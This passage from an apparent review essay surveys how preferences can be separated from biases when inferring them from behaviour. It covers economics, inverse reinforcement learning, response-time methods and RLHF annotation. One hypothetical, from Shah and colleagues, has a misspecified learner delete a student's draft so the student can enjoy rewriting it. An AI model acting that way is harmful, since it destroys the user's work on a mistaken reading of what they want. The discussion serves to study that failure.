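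If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code and see whether it estimated Bob's chances from the cards or from his manner. But the observer would have to assume that a variable named "card estimate" represented an estimate based on the cards. In a human brain, even finding the equivalent of the variables would be hard.

### What this means for the claim that biases help

In Chan and colleagues' most extreme example, each of a person's eight possible policies corresponds to a different value of a reward, so an observer who knows which policy goes with which value gains all 3 bits of information about the reward from the person's behaviour. If the observer thought all 40,320 ways of matching policies to values were equally likely, they would learn nothing about the reward from the same behaviour. The observer can therefore infer the reward only by combining the behaviour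 with prior knowledge of how the person plans.

An observer with partial knowledge of the matching still gets part of the gain. If the observer knew only that the matching was either the correct one or its exact reverse, each policy would leave two possible values, and the observer would gain 2 bits.

The theorem doesn't support the traditional assumption of perfect choice either. An observer who sees the café customer order A every day can infer that A is the favourite only by assuming that the customer picks what they like. Perfect choice is one possible planner, and behaviour alone can't show that it is the right one.

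### Mistakes that choices can reveal

Economists reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier about people who choose without error. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin imagine someone who always chooses cake over a painful death. This person might still be best off if death were the only option, because their well-being could depend on the options they have as well as on what they get. No choice could refute this, because death is never the only option when the person has a choice between the two. Common sense rules it out, and Kőszegi and Rabin argue that economists rely on this kind of common sense whenever they infer well-being from choices.

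If everyone has to make some assumptions, allowing for mistakes is not necessarily worse than assuming that people make none. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) proposes that an observer first make a weak assumption about preferences, which makes it possible to infer people's beliefs from their bets, and then compare those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, the observer looks for a general theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour in other settings.

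For example, suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times in a row. A bet on heads pays a dollar with probability 0.55 if the next flip is heads, and a bet on tails pays a dollar with probability 0.45 if it is tails. Someone who can choose either bet picks tails. If they value money equally whichever way the coin lands, they must think tails is more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

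The observer can then use the mistake to infer a preference. Suppose that after six heads, the same person would rather receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the other way round. After six tails, they want the opposite. Someone who knew the coin was fair would have no reason to prefer either arrangement, so the observer couldn't tell from their choice which berry they liked more. The person who commits the fallacy chooses to get blueberries on the outcome they think is due, so they must like blueberries more.

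The fallacy can also reveal how strong a preference is. In a similar example from the 2007 paper, someone who has just seen three heads prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Suppose their bets show that they put the chance of tails at 70 per cent, and that each extra piece of fruit adds the same value. An orange must then be worth at least about 1.8 times as much to them as an apple.

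In this case, a systematic mistake does make a preference easier to infer, and the observer learns the mistake from choices. But this doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. A person who enjoyed betting on a change in the coin would place the same bets, and Köszegi and Rabin exclude this possibility because it is implausible, not because any choice contradicts it. They acknowledge that their assumptions go beyond what choices can show, but they add evidence that a very modest assumption can be enough to separate preferences from mistakes.

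The assumption can also fail. An investor whose savings are in the stock market might bet on a crash because they would need the money more after one, even if they thought a crash was unlikely.

### Variables that affect only the future

Econometricians face the same problem when they estimate people's discount factor, which measures how much they care about the future. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward function equal to the logarithm of each action's probability fits any noisy behaviour perfectly. If a café customer orders A, B and C 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, the rewards are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Like the greedy explanation, this function rewards people for whatever they do, and it works for any discount factor.

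One way to separate preferences from biases is to assume that the reward is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want only to win the game. Suppose a server who is one point from winning the game wins 65 per cent of points when serving to the left and 60 per cent when serving to the right, but usually serves to the right. Under this assumption, the server must be wrong about which serve works better. Anderson and colleagues also restricted the form that beliefs could take, and concluded that distorted beliefs explain why professionals fall short of the best strategy. But if a server avoided serving to the left to protect a sore shoulder, anyone making the same assumption would mistake a preference for a false belief.

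A weaker assumption is an exclusion restriction, which requires some variable to affect a person's future prospects but not their immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give an example from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Under the price schedule in the data, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their drugs until their total for the year reached 2,510 dollars, and then the full cost up to a much higher limit. Below the threshold, a patient's total so far affects only how soon prices will rise, not the price or benefit of today's prescription.

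Suppose a patient decides in November and again in December whether to fill a prescription, and the total resets in January. The patient's choices are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and not filling the prescription is worth 0.

| Situation | Share who fill the prescription |
|---|---|
| November, far below the threshold | 80% |
| November, when filling it would raise December's price | 71.7% |
| December, at the low price | 80% |
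| December, at the full price | 50% |

In this model, the value of having a choice in December is minus the logarithm of the probability of not filling the prescription. This value is 1.61 at the low price and 0.69 at the full price, so the price rise lowers it by 0.92. In November, the prospect of this loss reduces the log odds of filling the prescription from 1.39 to 0.93, a fall of 0.46. The patient therefore gives next month's loss about half its full weight, a discount factor of 0.5. The observer can work this out without knowing in advance how much the patient values the drug.

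However, the patient has to know about the threshold. A patient who didn't know about it would fill 80 per cent of prescriptions in both November situations, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the patient didn't care about December.

In longer problems, an exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the data exactly. A person may respond weakly to a change in their prospects because they care little about the future, or because the change would make little difference to them.

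Separating short-sightedness from ordinary discounting is even harder. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who apply an extra discount to everything after the present. With an extra factor of 0.5 and an ordinary factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.45 of its value, and factors of 0.6 and 0.75 give the same result. Two exclusion restrictions usually narrow the possibilities to a few pairs of factors. But with realistic amounts of data, observers can estimate the product of the two factors well, but not each factor separately. The method also requires people to foresee their own bias, so it wouldn't work for the naïve gym member.

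Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for choices that only a present bias would produce, such as paying to restrict one's own future options. Another sign of present bias is a preference that reverses when both options are delayed by the same amount. For example, many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year.

An exclusion restriction is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because it limits which reward functions are possible. Its advantage over an assumption that merely sounds reasonable is that data can show it is wrong. The economists' model can fit any choices if it has no restrictions, but Abbring and Daljord show that under an exclusion restriction, some patterns of choice fit no discount factor.

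### Watching and intervening

An observer can also change what happens to a person and see how they respond. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) compare this approach with observation alone, using a simulated user who repeatedly chooses between options that can succeed or fail. The user learns from experience and usually picks the option that seems most likely to succeed. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

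Suppose a user misremembers results at a constant rate, recalling every success correctly but half of all failures as successes. Options that succeed 40 and 20 per cent of the time will seem to succeed 70 and 60 per cent of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed 70 and 60 per cent of the time will make choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based only on these choices can tell the two users apart better than a coin toss, however many choices it uses. An observer who also saw the real results could tell them apart, so the proof depends on the observer lacking information about the environment that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has.

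Other users have confirmation bias, and overlook failures more often as they grow more confident in an option. Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user may stick with an inferior option forever. To detect the bias, the observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, but a user who is biased enough and was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures made the two users' next choices almost completely different. Waiting for users to pick the option themselves took 27 rounds, but imposed about 40 per cent fewer failures on unbiased users.

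The two proofs concern different biases, so they don't show that intervention works in exactly the cases where watching doesn't. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. They also prove that forced failures reveal nothing about a user who sometimes misremembers successes but never failures, because such a user remembers every forced failure correctly.

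Intervention doesn't escape Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because the theorem already covers what a person would do after any number of forced failures. Someone who liked an option for its own sake would keep choosing it, just as a biased person would. Biechy and colleagues can diagnose a bias only because they assume that users want success and learn in a particular way. They note that their guarantees hold only for the types of user they consider, and that 16 forced failures in a row would frustrate real people or drive them away. They also argue for a strict ban on fabricating results, and say that safe tests need consent, low stakes and verifiable counter-evidence.

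### When reasonable assumptions disagree

All these replies therefore supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann ask for, and many of them are hard to doubt. Preferences are hardest to separate from biases when two plausible theories explain the same mistake. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would choose that now if she could, but asks for anaesthetic during labour.

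She may have underestimated the pain, because people who are comfortable find it hard to imagine being in pain. If so, her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have wanted all along to do without pain relief and given in to the immediate pain, in which case a helper should have held her to her earlier choice. She made a mistake under both explanations, but they imply opposite advice for the helper.

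More evidence could help. If she underestimated the pain because she was comfortable, her prediction should depend on how she feels when she makes it. Köszegi and Rabin give the example of diners who predict they will order a large meal if they are hungry and a small one if they are full, although their actual order depends only on how hungry they are when they order. A lack of self-control would not explain why their predictions change with how hungry they are when they predict.

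Another approach is to ask people what they would count as a mistake. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, laboratory participants first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many revised the choices to fit the rule. An observer can therefore use the person's own standard instead of the researcher's. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite older experiments in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument, and described their values differently depending on the order of the questions. An observer who relies on such answers still has to decide which to trust.

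## Learning a person's biases and preferences together

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that any method for learning biases and preferences from the same behaviour has to add an assumption. Some researchers assume that the person has one of a few known biases. Others use an algorithm to infer the whole planner, and assume that people use the same planner in similar tasks and do fairly well at them.

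### Choosing from a short list of biases

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. It considers people who don't discount the future, naïve people like the gym member, and sophisticated people, who foresee their own changes of mind. The learner computes a probability for every combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and error rate, as Ramachandran and Amir's method does for every candidate reward function.

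In the main example, someone walks towards a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. They started closer to an identical doughnut shop, and would have gone there if they had wanted a doughnut all along.

For example, suppose a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 18, and the person divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t.

| | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
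|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.43 (6 steps away) | 1.25 (7 steps) | 1.80 (9 steps) |
| At the turning, 6 steps later | further away | 5.00 (1 step) | 4.50 (3 steps) |

A naïve person sets off for the café but gives in to temptation at the turning. A sophisticated person might take an 11-step detour that avoids the second doughnut shop. The café is worth 1.50 at the start by that route, still more than the nearer doughnut shop.

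From the naïve person's mistake, the learner can infer that the café is worth between 14.3 and 20. If it were worth less, the person would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, they would have walked past the second one. If someone who didn't discount the future walked directly to the café, the learner could infer only that it was worth more than 10. The learner can find a lower and an upper limit without knowing how strong the naïve person's bias is. If the naïve person divides values by 1 + kt, the café must be worth between one and three times as much as a doughnut, whatever k is.

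These limits assume that the person makes no random errors and knows which places are open. A learner that can't assume this must consider more explanations. Someone who takes the detour might be avoiding temptation, or might have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues assign a probability to each explanation.

The researchers compared the learner's conclusions with those of people who saw the same routes. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had chosen the café before, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that the walker had given in to temptation or avoided it. Without this background, both the people and the learner favoured explanations based on false beliefs or a liking for one particular doughnut shop.

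In the last test, the walker chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The learner estimated a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 people also thought so. A learner that didn't allow for hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. But the margin of error on the 54 per cent was 7 points, so the result doesn't show that most people would infer a preference for the café. The walker was fictional, so there were no real preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard than human judgement.

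### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

A hotel guest turns the shower tap to the left, which in this shower makes the water colder. A learner that assumes the guest knows this will infer that they want a cold shower. But if the guest thinks left means hotter, they want a hot one.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a two-stage method for inferring such beliefs. First, the learner watches the person attempt tasks with known goals and looks for beliefs that would make the person's actions close to the best available. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. If the guest turns the tap left when asked for hot water, the learner can infer that the guest wants hot water the next time they turn it left.

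One known task may not be enough, because a learner that only sees someone walk to one destination can explain every step by supposing that they think any step leads straight there. Watching them walk to several destinations rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that the person expects each action to have an effect that some available action really has. Under this assumption, the guest might confuse left with right but wouldn't expect the tap to turn on the lights.

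In simulations on a grid, a learner that assumed people understood the controls failed to recover the rewards of those who didn't, while the two-stage learner recovered them accurately. Reddy and colleagues also tested a method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which suggests that the tasks with known goals provided much of the information.

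Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, trying to land on one of nine known sites. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the learner fitted their play with a model in which they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. It then replaced each of their actions with the one that would have the effect they seemed to expect. With this assistance, players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped even if the inferred beliefs were only roughly right. This part of the study did not test whether the learner could infer unknown preferences.

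### Learning the whole planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, represent the person's planner with a neural network instead of using a list of biases. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, the learner can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. If the network is already trained, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

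Both of their algorithms assume that the person plans in the same way in similar environments. The first also requires known rewards for some of these environments. It trains the network on those environments, then uses it to infer the rewards in the rest.

The second algorithm works without known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated perfect planners, then uses the trained network to make an initial estimate of the person's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together to fit the person's behaviour, which can move the network away from perfect planning.

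Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated person in 14-by-14 mazes in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. Half of the simulated people made random errors. Each half contained one person with no systematic bias, two hyperbolic discounters (one naïve and one sophisticated), one short-sighted person, and two who misjudged how often they would slip. For each kind of person, the researchers gave the algorithms complete policies for 8,000 mazes, and gave the first algorithm the rewards for 7,000 of them.

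The table shows how much of the attainable reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. All the learners except the last used the same type of network.

| Learner | People without random errors | People with random errors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
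| Learns the planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner, without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Assumes near-perfect choice and calculates plans exactly | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming either standard model, but much of this advantage came from not having to know in advance whether the person made random errors. For the six people without random errors, learning the planner did no better than assuming perfect choice, even though five of them had a systematic bias.

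Learning a bias helped most clearly with two hyperbolic discounters who also made random errors. With known rewards, the learner that inferred the bias achieved about 99 per cent of the attainable reward for both, compared with 77 and 75 per cent for a learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. Without known rewards, the bias-inferring learner achieved 76 and 77 per cent, so it gained almost nothing from learning the planner.

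Replacing an exact calculation with a network also reduced the reward achieved for a perfect chooser. The exact planner achieved 98.1 per cent of the attainable reward, and the first algorithm achieved 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues report 86.2 per cent for the second algorithm in their main text, but their appendix gives it 88.5 per cent and lists 86.2 per cent for a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn. Either way, the network lost around 10 points, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their conclusion fits the results for people who made no random errors, but for Boltzmann-rational people with no other bias, the exact planner achieved only 8.7 per cent, while both learned planners achieved 91 per cent.

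The learner that didn't start near optimal earned almost no reward but predicted behaviour best. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72 per cent of a perfect chooser's actions, compared with 62 and 64 per cent for the two main algorithms and 26 per cent for the exact planner. Prediction was hard because several actions were often equally good, but the result supports Steinhardt and Evans's warning that accurate predictions don't show that a learner has found the right preferences.

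The scores may also make the inferred rewards look more complete than they were. Shah and colleagues suggest that a learner could do well just by finding the best square in each maze and staying there. A high score therefore doesn't show that the learner ranked the other squares correctly.

### Habits

Laidlaw and Dragan's model of people who keep to their habits, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

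P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Before taking rewards into account, Laidlaw and Dragan also give more weight to policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. For the person who walks to work by route A although route B is shorter, suppose β times the advantage of always taking B is 2. With Laidlaw and Dragan's settings, the model gives route A a 20 per cent chance on the first day. If the person takes it, the chance rises to 71 per cent for the second day, and after four days on route A it reaches 93 per cent. The ordinary Boltzmann model, with the same gap of 2 between the routes on a single day, gives route A a 12 per cent chance each day, however often the person has taken it.

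A realistic task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network to turn random codes into policies, with better policies coming up more often. Watching a person then shows which codes fit their behaviour.

They also trained programs to cook with a partner. Programs trained with this model did better in all three kitchens than programs trained with the Boltzmann model, although the partner was a simulation based on human play. Surprisingly, programs with a memory of the partner's earlier moves did about as well as programs without one. The improvement may therefore have come from training with a wider range of partners rather than from adapting to each partner's habits.

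If the rewards are unknown, ten days on route A could reflect a habit or a liking for the scenery. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference, though they didn't test this. They warn that it may fail for people whose behavior is far from optimal.

### Differences in skill

When several people pursue the same goal, a learner can compare them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) assumes that each person has their own β and acts on the shared reward function plus a personal deviation. The learner estimates the shared reward function, the deviations and the β values together, and gives more weight to people with a high β.

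Suppose three office workers behave as if soup is worth 2, 3 and 4. The shared value could be 3, with deviations of −1, 0 and 1. It could also be 0, with deviations of 2, 3 and 4. Beliaev and Pedarsani choose between such explanations by penalising large deviations. If the penalty grows with the square of the deviation and the workers count equally, the total penalty is smallest when the shared value is the average, 3.

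Averaging removes individual quirks but leaves any bias that everyone shares. If all three workers were short-sighted and halved the value of soup because it took longer to fetch, they would behave as if it were worth 1, 1.5 and 2. The learner would then infer a shared value of 1.5.

In tests on a grid with five simulated people, the method performed 30.3 per cent better on average than standard inverse reinforcement learning. The personal deviations in these tests were random and averaged zero, which is the most favourable case for this approach. In the video game Space Invaders, adding recordings of human players to a program's demonstrations raised the method's score from 768 to 910, while a standard method stayed at about 755. This shows that the method can use mixed data, but a game score doesn't measure whether the inferred rewards are right, and Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee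 that they will be.

### What a driver overlooks

Some mistakes happen because people don't notice something. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who chooses which objects to think about and then plans as if nothing else were there. Noticing an object is worthwhile if it improves the plan by more than the effort of noticing, which the paper sets at 1 per object. The driver may also have a bias towards or against noticing certain types of object.

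Suppose noticing a patch of ice improves the driver's expected result by 5. Subtracting 1 for the effort of noticing leaves a value of 4, and under the model's Boltzmann rule the driver notices the ice 98 per cent of the time. A bias of −10 against ice lowers the value to −6, and the driver notices it only 0.2 per cent of the time. Now suppose that noticing a parked car avoids a loss of 100. Even a bias of −50 leaves a value of 49, so the driver always notices the car and the learner can't measure the bias.

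Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, with biases between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trips for each. The learner recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars.

They also tried to explain one driver's neglect of ice as a preference, by adding a reward for driving on it. The learner could adjust this reward, the rate of random errors and the discount factor. Even so, the fitted driver moved more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the destination. It also largely avoided one of two icy squares that the original driver crossed about equally often. With these limits on the planner and the reward function, the learner could not account for the bias as a preference, and the poor fit was a sign that its model was wrong.

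The learner recovered three biases about the position and movement of other cars from about 12 minutes of simulated driving per driver, in ten traffic scenes from real roads. Banerjee and colleagues gave it the true rewards and a fixed list of possible biases. They leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

### How far ahead people look

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used records of real people in two simulators. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. The learner trains several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. It then estimates which policy best describes people in each situation.

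On new episodes, this method predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers'. A standard method that assumes unlimited foresight predicted 55 and 63 per cent, and direct imitation, which infers no preferences, predicted 69 and 79 per cent.

The inferred preferences changed much less than the predictions. Rewards from the two methods had average correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of Kim and colleagues' method gave correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87 with each other, so variation between runs could explain much of the difference.

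The method's design also limits what it can learn about preferences from how far ahead people plan. While learning the rewards, it gives every planning depth equal weight. It then holds the rewards fixed and estimates when people look further ahead, so this second step can improve the predictions but cannot correct the inferred preferences.

### Using language models to explain mistakes

Researchers have also begun to use language models to recognise or describe a bias, which could remove the need to write a formula for each one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, which gives less weight to votes that a language model judges likely to be biased, turns the estimated probability of bias, D, into a value of β:

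β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a 90 per cent chance of being biased gets a β of 0.02, and one with a 10 per cent chance gets 0.98.

If someone with statistical training avoids a well-known trap, their choice keeps its full weight even though the question misleads most people. But the paper sets k and θ using examples with known correct answers, so the method still needs some evidence beyond the annotators' choices.

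In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), a language model receives a program that solves a grid puzzle and a person's wrong answer to that puzzle. It edits the program until the program produces the same wrong answer. The researchers generated 93,855 candidate programs for human mistakes on 723 puzzles. For grids of at least ten cells, they accepted programs whose output differed from the person's answer in at most two cells.

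This approach can describe mistakes that nobody has named, but it requires knowing what the person was trying to do and having a program that does it correctly. Different edits can also lead to the same answer, so a program that reproduces a mistake may not describe how the person made it.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents a method that works without a known goal. A language model proposes programs that might describe someone's behaviour, and Bayesian inference gives more weight to those that fit what the person has done. For the office worker, one program might be "buy a bun every afternoon". It would predict the next purchase correctly without showing whether the worker would rather have soup. To infer that, the learner would need a program that separated the worker's preferences from their way of choosing.

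### When the assumptions fail

| Method | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | The list of biases includes the person's own |
| Reddy and colleagues | Goals are known in several tasks, and beliefs are the same in new ones |
| Shah and colleagues, first algorithm | Rewards are known in many tasks, and the planner is the same in all of them |
| Shah and colleagues, second algorithm | The person is close to optimal, and the planner is the same in all tasks |
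| Laidlaw and Dragan | The reward is known, and the person is close to optimal |
| Beliaev and Pedarsani | People share a goal, and their deviations largely cancel out |
| Banerjee and colleagues | The reward is known, and the list of biases is complete |
| Kim and colleagues | One reward function applies at every planning depth, and the list of depths is suitable |

If a learner's list of possible biases omits the one a person has, the learner can attribute the person's mistakes to the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline because the student underestimated the work. A learner that can explain mistakes only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. In their example, it might even delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing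 it again.

Giving the learner a person's rewards causes a similar problem if those rewards are wrong. If the learner wrongly thinks a hotel guest wants hot water and sees them turn the tap left, toward cold, it will conclude that they have the directions reversed. It will then misread what they want every time they use the tap.

A bias may also differ between tasks. Shah and colleagues assume that it stays the same, but they call this assumption very strong because people have different rules of thumb for different activities. For example, the short-sighted office worker might be patient when playing games for points, and a learner trained on those games would then infer the wrong preferences from the worker's real purchases.

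People can also change over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the methods of Evans, of Reddy and of Laidlaw and Dragan all assume a fixed policy. Reddy and colleagues defend a similar assumption for people who have had some practice but still find the controls unintuitive. The assumption would fail for a hotel guest who first thought that left meant hotter. After one cold shower, the guest would start turning the tap right to get hot water, and a learner that assumed the guest still held the old belief would infer that the guest now wanted cold water.

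## Whether the advantage holds for real people

The claim that random errors reveal preferences depends on people making serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Psychologists have long found this pattern in tasks with a right answer, such as judging which of two lights is brighter. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes early studies that also found it in matters of taste. In one of these, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) offered people the same bets repeatedly. They used the bets each person accepted about half the time to estimate how much that person valued different sums of money. In the remaining decisions, people chose the option with the higher estimated value more consistently when the difference in value was larger.

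The Boltzmann formula also assumes that the noise has a particular shape, and an observer who gets the shape wrong can infer the wrong preference.

### When the more popular option is worth less

Suppose the café customer's tastes vary from day to day. On six days out of ten, A is worth 1 more to them than B, and on the other four, B is worth 3 more than A. They order A 60 per cent of the time, but B is worth 0.6 more on average. If a friend had to place the same order for every day of the month, B would be the better choice, but a learner using the Boltzmann formula would pick A.

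Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show how this can happen with money. Someone whose attitude to risk varies chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a 5 per cent chance of 20, and takes the certain payment 60 per cent of the time. The gamble is worth up to 0.83 less to them than the certain payment when they feel cautious, and up to 2.31 more when they feel daring. On average, it is worth slightly more.

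If the noise can have any shape, choice frequencies don't show which option has the higher average value. Even if someone picks A 99 times out of 100, B could have the higher average if it is worth vastly more on the one occasion they pick it. If the noise is symmetric, the option chosen more often must be the better one, but choices alone can't show whether the noise is symmetric.

### What hesitation reveals

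Response times can help, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. For example, if Maria and Tom each order A 60 times and B 40 times, their response times might still differ in a way that shows whose preference is stronger.

| Time taken to order | Maria: A | Maria: B | Tom: A | Tom: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 second | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Up to 2 seconds | 35 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
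| Any length of time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

For Maria, A is ahead of B at every time limit. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A must then have the higher average value, whatever the shape of the noise. If p is the share of all orders that are for A, their condition is

share of B orders placed within time t ≤ [ p / (1 − p) ] × share of A orders placed within time t, for every t

The proof assumes that a fast choice reflects a large difference in value at that moment. If A is ahead at every time limit, then differences above any given size favour A at least as often as they favour B, so the average difference can't favour B. Tom's fastest orders are mostly for B, which suggests that he sometimes wants B much more than A. Neither dish is ahead at every time limit for him, so the observer can't draw a conclusion.

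The observer only needs to know that larger differences in value lead to faster choices, not exactly how response times depend on those differences. That assumption could fail if, for example, B was harder to find on the menu.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that a person has never compared, even if the person hardly ever makes a mistake. Suppose a customer chooses between A and B 100 times and between A and C 100 times, and nearly always picks A. If the 50th-fastest choice of A takes 3 seconds when the alternative is B and 1 second when it is C, B must be closer in value to A, so the customer prefers B to C. This works because A's advantage is above its average on half of the occasions, and those are the 50 fastest choices of A.

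The published version of *Time Will Tell* (2021) applied these methods to choices between snacks. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, reports that they correctly predicted 81 per cent of the choices not used to infer the preferences. That paper tested the method on two sets of choices between gambles and predicted 76 and 72 per cent correctly. Standard methods, which assume particular shapes for the noise and the value of money, predicted at most 60 and 59 per cent. The advantage disappeared in a further test, which was to predict how often people would choose each option. That prediction required assuming that the noise had the same shape for every pair.

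These results show that real people's hesitation contains information about their preferences. But the method needs people to make the same choice many times, and it corrects for noise rather than systematic bias. If the short-sighted office worker grabs a bun without hesitating, their speed will make the mistaken preference for buns look stronger.

### Response times in preference learning

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, they show how response times can reveal whether pooled votes come from people who are all slightly unsure or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

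In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A stronger preference moves the evidence faster towards the threshold for the preferred option. If we ignore response times, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose annotators with no preference take 10 seconds on average to choose between two responses. If everyone slightly prefers the first response and picks it 70 per cent of the time, the average is 9.4 seconds. If 70 per cent of annotators strongly prefer the first response and the rest strongly prefer the second, with a score difference of 6 in each case, the average is 3.3 seconds. The votes are almost the same, but the average score difference in favour of the first response is 0.85 in the unsure group and 2.4 in the divided group.

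Echenique and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the average preference even if each annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice. The proof assumes that everyone follows the drift-diffusion model and needs the same amount of evidence to decide.

Researchers tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They measured how closely the estimated relative importance of money and delay matched a target, with 1 meaning an exact match. The method scored about 0.998, while using choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was small, and the target was itself an average of preferences estimated from each person's choices, so if those choices were biased, the target was too.

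Other work relaxes or extends this approach. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) develops a training method that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the inferred rewards. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a model can't adapt to every new person's preferences from choices alone, but can if it also has response times that follow the drift-diffusion model.

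Results with real annotators are less encouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank each annotator's comparisons by speed, so that a naturally slow annotator doesn't seem to have weak preferences. In simulations, their method matched the standard one with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. But response times didn't help when 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The workers also had to rate the answers and justify their preferences, so the recorded times may have been a poor measure of how long they took to choose.

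Agreement between annotators was more useful. Each comparison had four votes, and treating unanimous votes as stronger preferences raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. This fits the idea that inconsistent choices indicate weak preferences, although annotators may also disagree because they have different tastes.

### Two ways of measuring the same preference

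The argument also assumes that people have stable preferences that their errors can reveal. Economists have doubted this since the 1970s, because people often seem more cautious when they choose between gambles than when they price them. Someone might choose a safe bet over a risky one but put a higher price on the risky one.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, reanalysed 323 earlier experiments on this question. They also analysed 424 experiments in which the same people both made choices and stated valuations, giving 68,448 pairs of answers. People chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied in 72 per cent of the first set of experiments and 80 per cent of the second.

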